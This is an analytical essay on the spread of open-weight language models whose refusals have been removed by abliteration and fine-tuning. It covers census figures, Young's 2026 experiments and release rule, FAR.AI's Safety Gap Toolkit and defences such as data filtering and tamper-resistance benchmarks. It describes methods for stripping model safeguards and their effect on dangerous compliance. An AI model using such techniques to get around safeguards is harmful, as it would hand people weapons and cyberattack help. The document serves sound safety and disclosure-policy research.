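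The law firm Akerman wrote in an alert that the research had been public since 2024 and that the tool's contribution was to automate it, so that people could apply the technique in minutes on consumer hardware without specialist knowledge. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, said that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do work once done by a senior data scientist. That can only be true of small models, since a laptop at that price can't hold a large one in memory.

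The tool contains little that Arditi's team would have considered a discovery. Its author took a known idea and built software that lets people use it without understanding it. An evaluator applying Shevlane's test would have found little creativity in the tool and might have judged it safe to publish.

The tool's developer doesn't accept that it is dangerous, and told NPR that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. The developer also objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that letting only the powerful use unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". This second argument is about who should control AI, and would apply even if the tool had a large effect.

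### The 10a Labs census

The most detailed count of what followed comes from 10a Labs, an AI security company. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), its researchers searched one of the main websites for sharing open-weight models. They used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 candidate models from January 2024 to early March 2026. They used GPT-5 to sort these, which eliminated 30% as irrelevant.

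Of the 12,360 remaining entries, 3,471 were original uploads of models with their refusals removed. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of such models. Compression stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it fits on an ordinary computer, and does not change whether the model refuses. On average, other people repackaged each original 2.4 times. The remaining entries were harmful datasets and blends of several models.

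The researchers found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's original models.

| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New original models a month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Producers so far, at the end of the period | Roughly 640 | Over 1,055 |
| New producers a month, calculated from the totals | About 29 | About 92 |
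| Share of new originals made with the tool | None | Roughly 54% |

The producer figures in the second row are running totals, so they would have risen even if nothing had changed. The third row is a better guide, and it suggests that newcomers were arriving about three times as fast as before. They were also more likely to continue, as about half of the tool's users published only one model, compared with around 70% of those who used fine-tuning. One user worked through 72 model families in 79 days.

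The census has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers list. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown. The figures count uploads, not distinct models, and leave out other websites and private copies. For 21% of the originals, the description didn't indicate the method, and a further 17% were abliterated by a method the researchers couldn't identify. The census is probably also biased towards recent models, because it would miss any that their owners uploaded in 2024 and deleted before the search. These weaknesses could not easily produce a jump of that size in a single month, but they do make the exact ratio of 338 to 89 less certain.

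### Did the paper cause the growth?

The paper had an early effect on people with some skill. An abliterated Llama 3 was available within days, and Lin's team found hundreds of abliterated models before the tool existed. But wider use may have depended on the tool, since output per month in the census nearly quadrupled after it appeared, some 19 months after the preview.

Another possibility is that the growth had little to do with either the paper or the tool. People were already removing refusals in large numbers before the paper came out. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new models without safeguards in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that growth was fastest in the second half of 2024 and that the surges seemed to follow the release of major open-weight models, which gave people something new to alter. Growth slowed in 2025, when fewer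 notable models came out. The second half of 2024 was also just after Arditi's paper, so the timing fits either explanation, but the paper can't have caused the surges of 2023.

More models also became available to alter. The Chinese share of new uploads in the 10a Labs census rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of the popularity of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba.

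The census figures suggest that the tool accounts for roughly three-quarters of the later increase. If it produced 54% of the 338 models a month, that is about 183, which leaves about 155 made with other or unrecorded methods. Those 155 are still well above the earlier average of 89, so something else, such as new base models or the general trend, accounts for the rest of the increase. The estimate could be too low, because some of the 155 may have been made with the tool without being labeled as such, or too high, because some of the tool's users would otherwise have used an older script.

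The tool therefore seems to have been the main cause of the jump in late 2025, and it depended on the paper. The jump might still have happened without the paper. Fine-tuning also had convenient software, and Lin and colleagues found 451 models whose makers had used it. A determined programmer could have built a simple refusal remover with that software and a public dataset. Such a tool would have been slower and needed better hardware, so fewer people would probably have used it.

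### More models, but how much more use?

A large number of refusal-free models doesn't imply a large amount of misuse, because someone who wants help with a crime needs only one good model. The hundredth altered version of Qwen adds almost nothing to what the first ten offered. The tool matters more for newly released models, where it shortens the wait for a version without refusals, and for users who want to alter a model that nobody else has altered.

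10a Labs also searched a public code-sharing site and found 1,643 applications built on refusal-free models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared, and coincided with improvements to a service that lets a programmer add a model to an application with a single command. 10a Labs concluded that the number of applications tracks how easy models are to install and run more closely than how many models exist.

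A single family of models powers 30% of the applications, largely because that service offers it by default. The family dates from 2023, and its creator made the early versions by fine-tuning on data without refusals, so its share isn't a result of Arditi's paper. GPT-5 classed a quarter of all the applications as explicitly malicious, including some for hacking and fraud, but the census doesn't show how many people used them, what harm they did, or how much of any harm resulted from the paper.

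Downloads follow a similar pattern, although the totals are much larger. Lin and colleagues stopped collecting data in July 2025 but still identified 11,598 models without safeguards, over three times as many as the originals in the 10a Labs census. Most of the difference comes from what they counted. About three-quarters of their models were compressed copies, which 10a Labs counted separately, and they also included models that never had safeguards.

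Those models dominate the downloads. The whole group was downloaded about 179 million times, an average of 15,461 per model. The ten most popular account for almost half of that total, and the leader, with nearly 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral. None of the ten is abliterated. Most are general-purpose models that their developers released with little or no safety training, and many of the people who downloaded them must have had normal reasons.

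| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | Early March 2026 |
| Models counted | 11,598 | 8,608 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Includes models that never had safeguards | Yes | Not by design | Not by design |
| Downloads | About 179 million, calculated from the average | 43.1 million | Not reported |

Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million comes from models that people had labelled with words such as "uncensored", so it is more relevant here. He warned that it measures distribution, not users, since one person may download the same model many times. His search terms also included "roleplay", which would have brought in some models made for fiction. NPR reported that the same website listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

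The direct evidence of misuse is thin, and NPR called it anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the automatic tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Before the tool existed, Lin and colleagues had searched 16,106 listings on three criminal forums and found 32 about models without safeguards. In some of these, experienced users taught newcomers how to set up their own. Because people run these models on their own computers, most of their use can't be observed, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that the true number is small.

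### Packaging as a business

Users don't even need to run the automatic tool's single command if they download a model that someone else has already altered. If they use a hosted model, they don't need a computer that can run it either. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that paid a well-known producer to make a refusal-free model. Volunteers then repackaged that model 73 times. The same service sells access to another model altered with the automatic tool.

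In September 2026 the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported that a start-up had begun selling a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released the month before, with its refusals removed by the same kind of weight editing. The company offers it for offensive computer security work and for testing other AI systems. The company says the model still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers don't need expertise or hardware, and some may be professionals whose legitimate work mainstream models refuse to do.

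By then the models had become more useful to an attacker. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the newsletter Transformer that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. The 2024 argument that abliteration barely changed the risk of open weights was based partly on models that couldn't do much damage.

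The hosting website removed one version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found others still available. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies. Acting against those three accounts would slow the spread more than pursuing over a thousand producers. However, one of the three was gone by the time the census came out, and copies of its models were still circulating.

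Alan Woodward, a computer security specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone was different. Arditi's paper differs from most of what came after it in the same way. Arditi is less comfortable than he was in 2024, and said "I honestly feel a bit torn" when asked whether websites should allow abliterated models.

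The paper has also helped defenders. In September 2026, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented a way to protect a model by editing its weights before release. According to *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026), the defence cut the standard attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 85% to 1.8%, and kept it below 10% across six families of models. The defence was weaker against the automatic tool, whose success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%. The researchers probably couldn't have designed it without knowing about the refusal direction, so it is the kind of benefit Arditi's team had hoped for. But it arrived more than two years after the attack, and it can protect only models that developers haven't released yet. Attackers who meet a protected model can also go back to fine-tuning.

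## A 2026 study of refusal removal: what it released, and whether old methods still work

A published method becomes less dangerous over time if new models resist it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested whether abliteration still worked on recent models when the method was about two and a half years old. Young, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, applied several refusal-removal methods to ten open-weight models, producing 46 altered models. About three-quarters of these refused fewer than half of the harmful requests he tried, and he had to decide who could have access to the altered models.

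### A release rule based on what others had published

Young found that other people had already put refusal-free versions of nine of the ten original models online, and he gave this as his reason for releasing his own. The exception was OLMo-2-32B, from the research institute Ai2, and he put the versions built on it behind a request form.

| Original model | Altered versions | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
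| Eight of the ten | 36 | Open to anyone | Refusal-free versions were already public |
| OLMo-2-32B | 5 | Request form with automatic approval | Young found no public version |
| Gemma-2-27B | 5 | Withheld | Google's terms may forbid sharing them |

Young also published his code, the configuration of every run, the logs, and the automatic judges' label for each answer. Most of the released models come with files that let the removal software repeat the process. He kept the answers to harmful requests private.

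This rule is based on the rediscovery argument. Arditi's team had made a similar argument about open-weight models in general, and Young applied it to each model separately. The BadLlama team also knew that refusal-free versions of its model were public, but still kept its own weights private.

The rule didn't settle whether Young could share his versions of Gemma-2-27B, since refusal-free versions of that model were public too. Google's policy for the model forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters" but doesn't define a safety filter, and Young couldn't say that sharing his versions was allowed. He made them private on 9 November 2026, the day after he checked the licence. The newer Gemma-4-31B has a permissive licence, so anyone can download his altered versions of it.

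Neither the rule nor the licences depend on how capable a model is. Young's restrictions applied to the two models that scored lowest of the ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The original Gemma-2-27B scored 42.8% and OLMo-2-32B scored 52.6%, while the highest-scoring model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 85.6%.

### What automatic approval prevents

To get one of the OLMo-2-32B versions, a person needs an account on the hosting website and must agree to share their contact details with Young. The website approves the request automatically. Young acknowledges that this "does not limit who can obtain the weights".

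The form records who asked, which might help an investigator later and may deter some people who don't want to leave their details. But someone planning a crime can register with a throwaway address or wait for another user to post a copy elsewhere.

By Young's reasoning, OLMo-2-32B was the only model where his release changed what people could get. Withholding that version would therefore have achieved the most, but the effect would still have been modest. Each of his searches on the larger models took between 10 and 96 minutes on one GPU, so anyone able to run the public software could have made their own version in an afternoon. People who can only use a finished model would have had to wait for someone else to make one. Young could have approved requests by hand, which would have served researchers nearly as well but taken up his time.

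### Whether one more copy matters

Young claims only that comparable models are available, "not that they are equally effective". He tested eight public versions of five of the original models. Four of the eight refused less often than his own best version of the same model. For Qwen3.8-27B, one public version refused 1.4% of harmful requests and Young's best refused 14.0%, so an attacker who wants a compliant copy of that model has no reason to choose his.

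The argument is weaker for three other models whose altered versions Young released openly. He confirmed that other public altered versions of these models existed but didn't measure how often those versions refused. If they work badly, his could be a real improvement.

His versions are also better documented. He reports how often each one still refuses and how much ability it lost, so a user doesn't have to try several poorly labelled models to find a good one. This saves little effort for anyone who can download three models and compare them. Researchers need the same figures, but he could have published them without the weights.

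Young says he also released the weights so that other people can check his results on the exact models he tested, because rebuilding a model from its stored configuration didn't always reproduce it. When he rebuilt models on different hardware, the number of refusals changed by five to nine per hundred requests in four of them. This is a good reason to give the weights to researchers who ask for them, but not to release them to everybody.

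The other reason is that fixed models give people something to test defences and detectors against. This works for detectors, but testing a defence means protecting a model first and then attacking the protected version. An altered copy of the unprotected model is useful mainly for comparison, so Young's code helps more with testing defences than his weights do.

As a general policy, Young's rule would hold back very little. Russinovich (2026) writes in *Fool's Gold* that public abliterated versions of essentially every popular model appear within days of its release, so an evaluator following the rule would rarely have to wait longer than that. Each new upload also becomes part of the justification for the next. The rule is reasonable where several public versions exist and somebody has checked that they work, but Young checked this for only some of his models.

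### Five pairs of models

The developer of the automatic removal tool had reported that older forms of abliteration increasingly fail on the latest models, and had offered a newer method. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each made up of an earlier and a later release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart.

He removed each model's refusals with three or four methods that rely on the refusal direction, and separately with the newer method, which doesn't. Every search had the same number of attempts and the same limit on how far it could change the model's responses to harmless requests. He then gave each altered model 972 harmful requests not used in the search. Of these, 772 came from four public test sets, and the other 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection that Young had helped compile. He used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to identify refusals.

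If newer models were harder to alter, they would keep more of their refusals. The table gives the change from the older model to the newer one in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Older and newer model | Before removal | After direction-based methods (average) | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
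| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models did not consistently resist refusal removal better than older ones. The newer OLMo model resisted the direction-based methods much more than its predecessor did, but not the newer method. The newer Mistral model kept about as many refusals as the older one, even though it had started with many more. In the small Qwen pair, the newer model kept more refusals after removal, but its refusal rate had also been about 16 points higher beforehand, so most of that difference may come from stricter training rather than resistance to removal.

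The results also depended on which requests were tested. The newer Gemma model retained 49.3 points more refusals than the older one on the malicious-code requests but 6.8 points fewer on the public test sets, so the pair's overall rise of 4.7 points came entirely from the malicious-code requests.

### One run and one judge

Young ran each search on the larger models only once, though the searches involve chance. When he repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair, every result changed, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point rise after the newer method disappeared. Young used these repeats to estimate how much the other results might vary. Of the differences between older and newer models, only OLMo's 36.9-point rise could be distinguished from noise under both assumptions he tried, and even that finding holds only if his best estimate of the noise is about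 right.

Nobody checked the judge's decisions by hand. The tool counts refusals by searching for stock phrases, and its counts on the altered models differed from WildGuard's by an average of seven points per model. The OLMo result is a particular concern because Ai2 made both WildGuard and the OLMo models, and the models' training data included prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. A second judge from a different developer still showed a rise of 32.3 points, so the result probably isn't an artefact of the first judge.

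"Harder" here refers only to the refusals left after Young's short search with a fixed limit. An attacker can search for longer or accept more damage to the model, and people do get further, since four public versions refused less than his best. Russinovich tested eight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and found a working attack for each.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about any one pair, but better evidence against the broad claim that newer models resist refusal removal, because the direction of the results varies between pairs.

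### How long a published method stays useful

If newer models had resisted every method, the method in Arditi's paper would have mattered less each year. It would have worked only on old models, which fall further behind in ability. An evaluator could have waited a year or two and then published a method with little concern.

Young's results don't support that plan. Qwen3.8-27B came out in August 2026, more than two years after the paper, and one of the direction-based methods still cut the model's refusal rate from 89.9% to 14.0%. The twelve months that the Frontier Model Forum suggested would have been far too short for this method to stop working.

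The idea has lasted, but the original instructions may not have. Other people have revised the method since 2024, and software now adjusts it to each model. Russinovich notes that textbook versions of the attack can fail on models where community-developed versions succeed. Someone with current software would probably succeed on a 2026 model where someone with only the 2024 paper might fail. A published method can therefore stay useful for as long as somebody maintains it, and its original authors don't control whether anyone does.

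A model's resistance to one method also offers limited protection. One of Young's methods left Gemma-4-31B refusing about as often as before, but all the others made it refuse less. An auditor who had tried only the first would have called the model resistant. An attacker who knows several published methods can try another when one fails.

### Defences that followed the attack

Publication also gave defenders something to work on, and they responded fairly quickly. Five months after Arditi's preview, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), some of them at Meta, reported in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that many jailbreak prompts work by suppressing the refusal direction. They trained models to keep refusing while a simulated attack erased that direction. According to Young, removing the direction from a small Llama 3 model succeeded 53% of the time without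 this training and 10% with it. Because the training also protects against jailbreak prompts, it could help hosted models as well as open ones.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) set out to defend against Arditi's attack. They suspected that it works because models refuse in short, formulaic sentences, so they trained three small models to explain the topic, refuse, and give a reason. After abliteration, these models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, compared with 13% to 21% for the ordinary versions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a defence that uses Arditi's method of finding the refusal direction, and *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) reuses public prompt collections from earlier work on removing refusals.

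These papers are strong evidence that publishing the attack prompted research on defences, but it is less clear how much protection that research provides. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that the Carnegie Mellon defence, which held the standard attack's success rate below 10%, failed up to 65% of the time on Llama 3 against an attacker who adapted to it. The best older defence in the comparison did only slightly better, at 58%. Young also cites work in which abliteration still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on models protected against harmful fine-tuning, so a developer who prepares for one published attack may remain exposed to another.

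Russinovich assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals, so his defence trains the model to give convincing but wrong answers once they do. In seven of the eight models he tested, an automatic judge found a fatal error in 51% to 90% of the answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests. Attackers could recover some correct answers by asking 64 times and combining the results, which produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested requests on one model and 62.5% on another. The defence also fails if the developer has already released an unprotected version.

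Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, say that researchers have tested earlier defences against too few attacks. They ran seven defences, including their own, against five attacks on eight models, and theirs had the best average score. One of the five attacks was the automatic removal tool, which Muhamed and colleagues had also used. Packaging abliteration as a tool made it easy for novices, but it also gave defenders a standard attack to test against.

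Young's experiment can't show whether developers have adopted any of this work. The Carnegie Mellon and INSEP papers appeared after the last model he tested came out, and he didn't investigate why the newer OLMo model was more resistant. One possible reason is that it learned to vary how it phrases refusals, which researchers have linked to abliteration working less well on a much smaller OLMo model.

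Arditi's team could have sent the method privately to the main model developers, and Meta's researchers might then have produced something like the 2024 defence. But Abu Shairah's team, at a university in Saudi Arabia, and Brugere's, at the bank J.P. Morgan, would not have been obvious recipients.

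## FAR.AI's public toolkit for testing models with their safeguards removed

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California, wanted people to use refusal removal as a test, whereas Arditi's team had published abliteration partly so that others could check a claim about how models work. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025) describes free software that removes a model's refusals and compares its behaviour before and after. The researchers hoped developers would run it on their own models and outsiders would use it to check what developers said. The toolkit is the strongest case so far for publishing a method in full, because the test is only useful if many people can run it.

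### Almost everything but the finished model

The toolkit removes refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration. FAR.AI took both methods from earlier work, including work by Lermen's and Arditi's teams. The software also searches for good training settings automatically.

FAR.AI released data as well as code. The training data consists of 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, plus two sets of conversations that contain only safe answers. The test data consists of 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An appendix gives the training settings for each model. The release covers everything on the six-level scale of disclosure except an altered model, which anyone can soon produce by running the code.

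FAR.AI's 51 examples, the kind of data that Lermen's team and Volkov withheld, are probably less sensitive than they sound. In the samples printed in the paper, the answers are mostly agreements to help followed by requests for more details, so they train a model to comply without giving it much information about weapons.

FAR.AI withheld the answers to its 1,111 test questions to avoid spreading dangerous information. This may not limit the test much, since it measures only whether a model tries to answer. The toolkit also does not include something more valuable, a set of realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts. The team knew of no such set and thought that publishing one could be a serious security risk. Shevlane and colleagues had given a similar warning about evaluation datasets.

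### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

Without expert answers, Dombrowski and colleagues had to estimate how well a model could give accurate, usable help with a dangerous request. They call this ability the model's effective dangerous capability and calculate it from two simpler measurements.

Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to dangerous work. The software records the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. Compliance is the share of the dangerous test questions that the model tries to answer, according to an automatic judge.

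Effective dangerous capability is accuracy multiplied by compliance. For example, a model that scores 0.70 for accuracy and complies with 5% of dangerous requests would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If removing its refusals raised compliance to 95% and left accuracy unchanged, the figure would rise to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safety gap is the difference, 0.63.

The next table shows the biology results for the Llama 3 family after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples. The last three columns are calculated from the rounded figures in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*.

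| Parameters | Accuracy after removal | Compliance before | Compliance after | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

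The gap roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest, but it dipped at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18% of the requests with its safeguards in place. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, so Meta's safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

The gap also widened in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, from about 0.03 at 1.5 billion parameters to about 0.6 at 32 billion. But the unaltered small Qwen models already complied with around three-quarters of the biology questions, so there were few refusals to remove. Fine-tuning made the smallest one, with half a billion parameters, comply less often. Over half of the widening between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters came from the larger model refusing more before its safeguards were removed. A wide gap can therefore mean that the original model refused often,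 and a model released with no safeguards would have almost no gap. The score after removal is more useful than the gap for judging the risk of releasing a model.

Even that score is a rough estimate. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do worse on truly dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP, which would make their estimate too high. Guessing also inflates the score, since a model that knew nothing and refused nothing would get about 0.25. Another team found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, which makes the 1-billion-parameter Llama's 57% look less alarming. The score is better for comparing versions of a model than for estimating how much help a criminal would get.

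### Checking what developers say

Developers of open-weight models usually test only the version they plan to release. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what three large developers had published and found little testing beyond that. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 included a brief safety test on subjects such as crime and fraud. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations.

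*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) later examined the reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss described testing what the model would do after someone had tampered with it. Outsiders could not tell whether the other developers had run such tests privately.

The largest Llama model complied with 3% of the dangerous biology questions as released and 80% after training on 51 examples. If one of these reports gave only the first figure, it would be accurate and reassuring but would leave out the second. Because FAR.AI published the code and the questions, a university or a government can run the same test on a new model and compare the result with the developer's account. If FAR.AI had published only its scores, readers would have had to trust it as they trust Meta.

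However, not everyone can afford the hardware to check. The software can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end GPUs, but FAR.AI needed a separate setup to fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

### Tests that are too weak

An evaluator who is bad at removing refusals will make a model look safer than it is. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.53 after fine-tuning on harmful examples. After abliteration, it complied with 98% of the biology questions and scored about 0.73, so an evaluator who had tried only fine-tuning would have reported a score about a quarter too low. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the model's answers to trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while abliteration lowered it only to 92%.

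But abliteration failed on the smallest Qwen model, and FAR.AI couldn't make a good abliterated version of the largest Llama. Evaluators need several methods, and a team that had to invent its own might well stop after the first one that seemed to work.

Weak tests are an even bigger problem for people who build defences. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a way of training models to withstand harmful fine-tuning. The researchers tested it thoroughly by most standards, with 26 attacks on its biology safeguards, and concluded that the problem was solvable. Other researchers then showed that small changes to the attacks' settings could remove the safeguards.

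All 26 attacks used fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried abliteration instead in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. It raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 5% to 26% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama with this defence, and from 2% to 73% with a second defence. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, which overstates what one attempt would achieve. But ten variants chosen in advance recovered 85% of the full success rate on average, so an attacker could get most of the effect without trying all 96.

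According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams run the tests, the best defences withstand only around several hundred training steps. Part of the reason is that developers choose which attacks to test and have little incentive to look for one that breaks their own defence.

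FAR.AI researchers helped build a larger set of tests, *TamperBench*, to deal with this. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write that research on tampering faces a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models, five of which had special defences, and searched for the best settings for each pairing of attack and model. For every model, at least one attack worked without lowering the model's score on a general test by more than a tenth. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, a combination of jailbreaks and fine-tuning that FAR.AI had helped develop and publish.

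One of their experiments shows how much the choice of attack matters. A defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the attack was deliberately weakened. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82, so a team that ran only the weak test could in good faith have greatly overestimated the defence.

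### How *Deep Ignorance* used published attacks

Most of these defences try to preserve a model's refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In FAR.AI's terms, they aimed to lower accuracy so that compliance would matter less.

The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, removed text related to biological threats from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program searched each document for suspicious terms, and in the strictest version the team discarded every document it flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on a harder version of the WMDP biology questions.

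The team had to attack its own models to show that this would last. It fine-tuned them on scientific text about the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the older defences the team tested.

Published attacks made that comparison possible. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attacks with those in ten earlier papers, and used more steps and more distinct examples than any of them. If the earlier teams had kept their methods private, readers would have had little basis for judging whether 10,000 steps was a lot. O'Brien's team introduced no new attacks, so it could demonstrate the defence without giving attackers a new method.

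The tests also showed that a filtered model could use a passage containing the answer if the researchers supplied one. An existing defence that disrupts a model's handling of harmful text prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The team warned that its attacks could show only the minimum an attacker might achieve.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used the running time published by O'Brien's team to calculate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100. That is far more work than removing refusals, but it would hardly stop a serious attacker. They then tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences, training some without any viral proteins. Restoring the lost performance took about $80 of computing even for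 the largest model.

Both estimates assume the attacker already has suitable data. Evaluators should publish costs, because "10,000 steps" and "under $100" give very different impressions of the same defence.

The work has already led to stronger defences. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering with training that suppressed the unwanted knowledge, using medical knowledge as a test case. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore that knowledge as with filtering alone.

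### What the code offers an attacker

Someone who wants to misuse a model can run FAR.AI's code as easily as an evaluator can. The code combines two methods for removing safeguards with training data and an automatic search for settings, so the user has little left to work out. Even the code for measuring results could help, by showing which altered copy of the model had kept most of its ability. The paper's impact statement says the authors hope to encourage better testing and stronger safeguards, but it doesn't discuss misuse of the code.

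The usual reply is that attackers already had equivalents. Arditi's working code and hundreds of abliterated models were public. Attackers may not need harmful training data either. When FAR.AI trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 conversations with only safe answers, its compliance with the dangerous biology questions rose from 0% to 86%, a higher rate than training on the 51 harmful examples produced.

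This reply is less convincing for beginners, who depend on packaged tools, but FAR.AI built its package for researchers with powerful machines. Beginners have simpler tools, and one of these accounted for most of the surge in refusal-free models that 10a Labs recorded four months after FAR.AI's paper. No one has ruled out misuse of FAR.AI's code, but it doesn't seem to have caused the surge.

FAR.AI could have released only the toolkit's measurement tools and left evaluators to remove refusals with their own methods. That would have given attackers less, but scores would have depended on each evaluator's skill, and a low score could have meant either that the model was safe or that the evaluator had done a poor job of removing its refusals.

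FAR.AI handled hosted models differently. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that the organisation found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and worked with both companies to reduce the risks. Private disclosure would have achieved much less for Llama, because Meta couldn't fix the copies people had already downloaded.

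In the post announcing the toolkit, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the team said it might do for open-weight models what they thought AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems, had done for those systems, which was to spur work on making them harder to fool. A standard attack is useful because it keeps defenders from choosing a weaker one to test against, but defenders need access to it.

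### Access for vetted researchers

One compromise is to give sensitive material only to researchers who apply for it. The scientific text that O'Brien's team used to attack its models is available on these terms. The team itself released its code and models but withheld the documents it had filtered out of the training data. The BadLlama team had earlier offered its test questions on request.

Vetting makes most sense when an attacker lacks the necessary data. That is rarely the case for removing refusals, but teaching a model knowledge it never learned takes a large collection of relevant text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this requirement is. Someone who knows the subject could probably assemble a similar collection from published papers, so vetting would mostly delay people without that knowledge.

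Someone also has to decide who gets access, and an automatic form like Young's keeps out almost nobody. Developers would be a poor choice because they would be picking their own critics, and Casper and colleagues report that some major developers already put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing. Casper and colleagues also want researchers to be open about methods and evaluations as well as weights. A government institute or an independent body would be better placed to handle applications, though students and small teams without connections might still struggle to get approval.

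Those drawbacks are hard to justify for code that combines methods already in public use, but easier to justify for expert answers to dangerous questions, which could teach a model something new. FAR.AI's toolkit lets researchers add their own private datasets, so an institute could keep such answers secret, run the public code on them, and publish only the scores.

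## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss: method described, models kept

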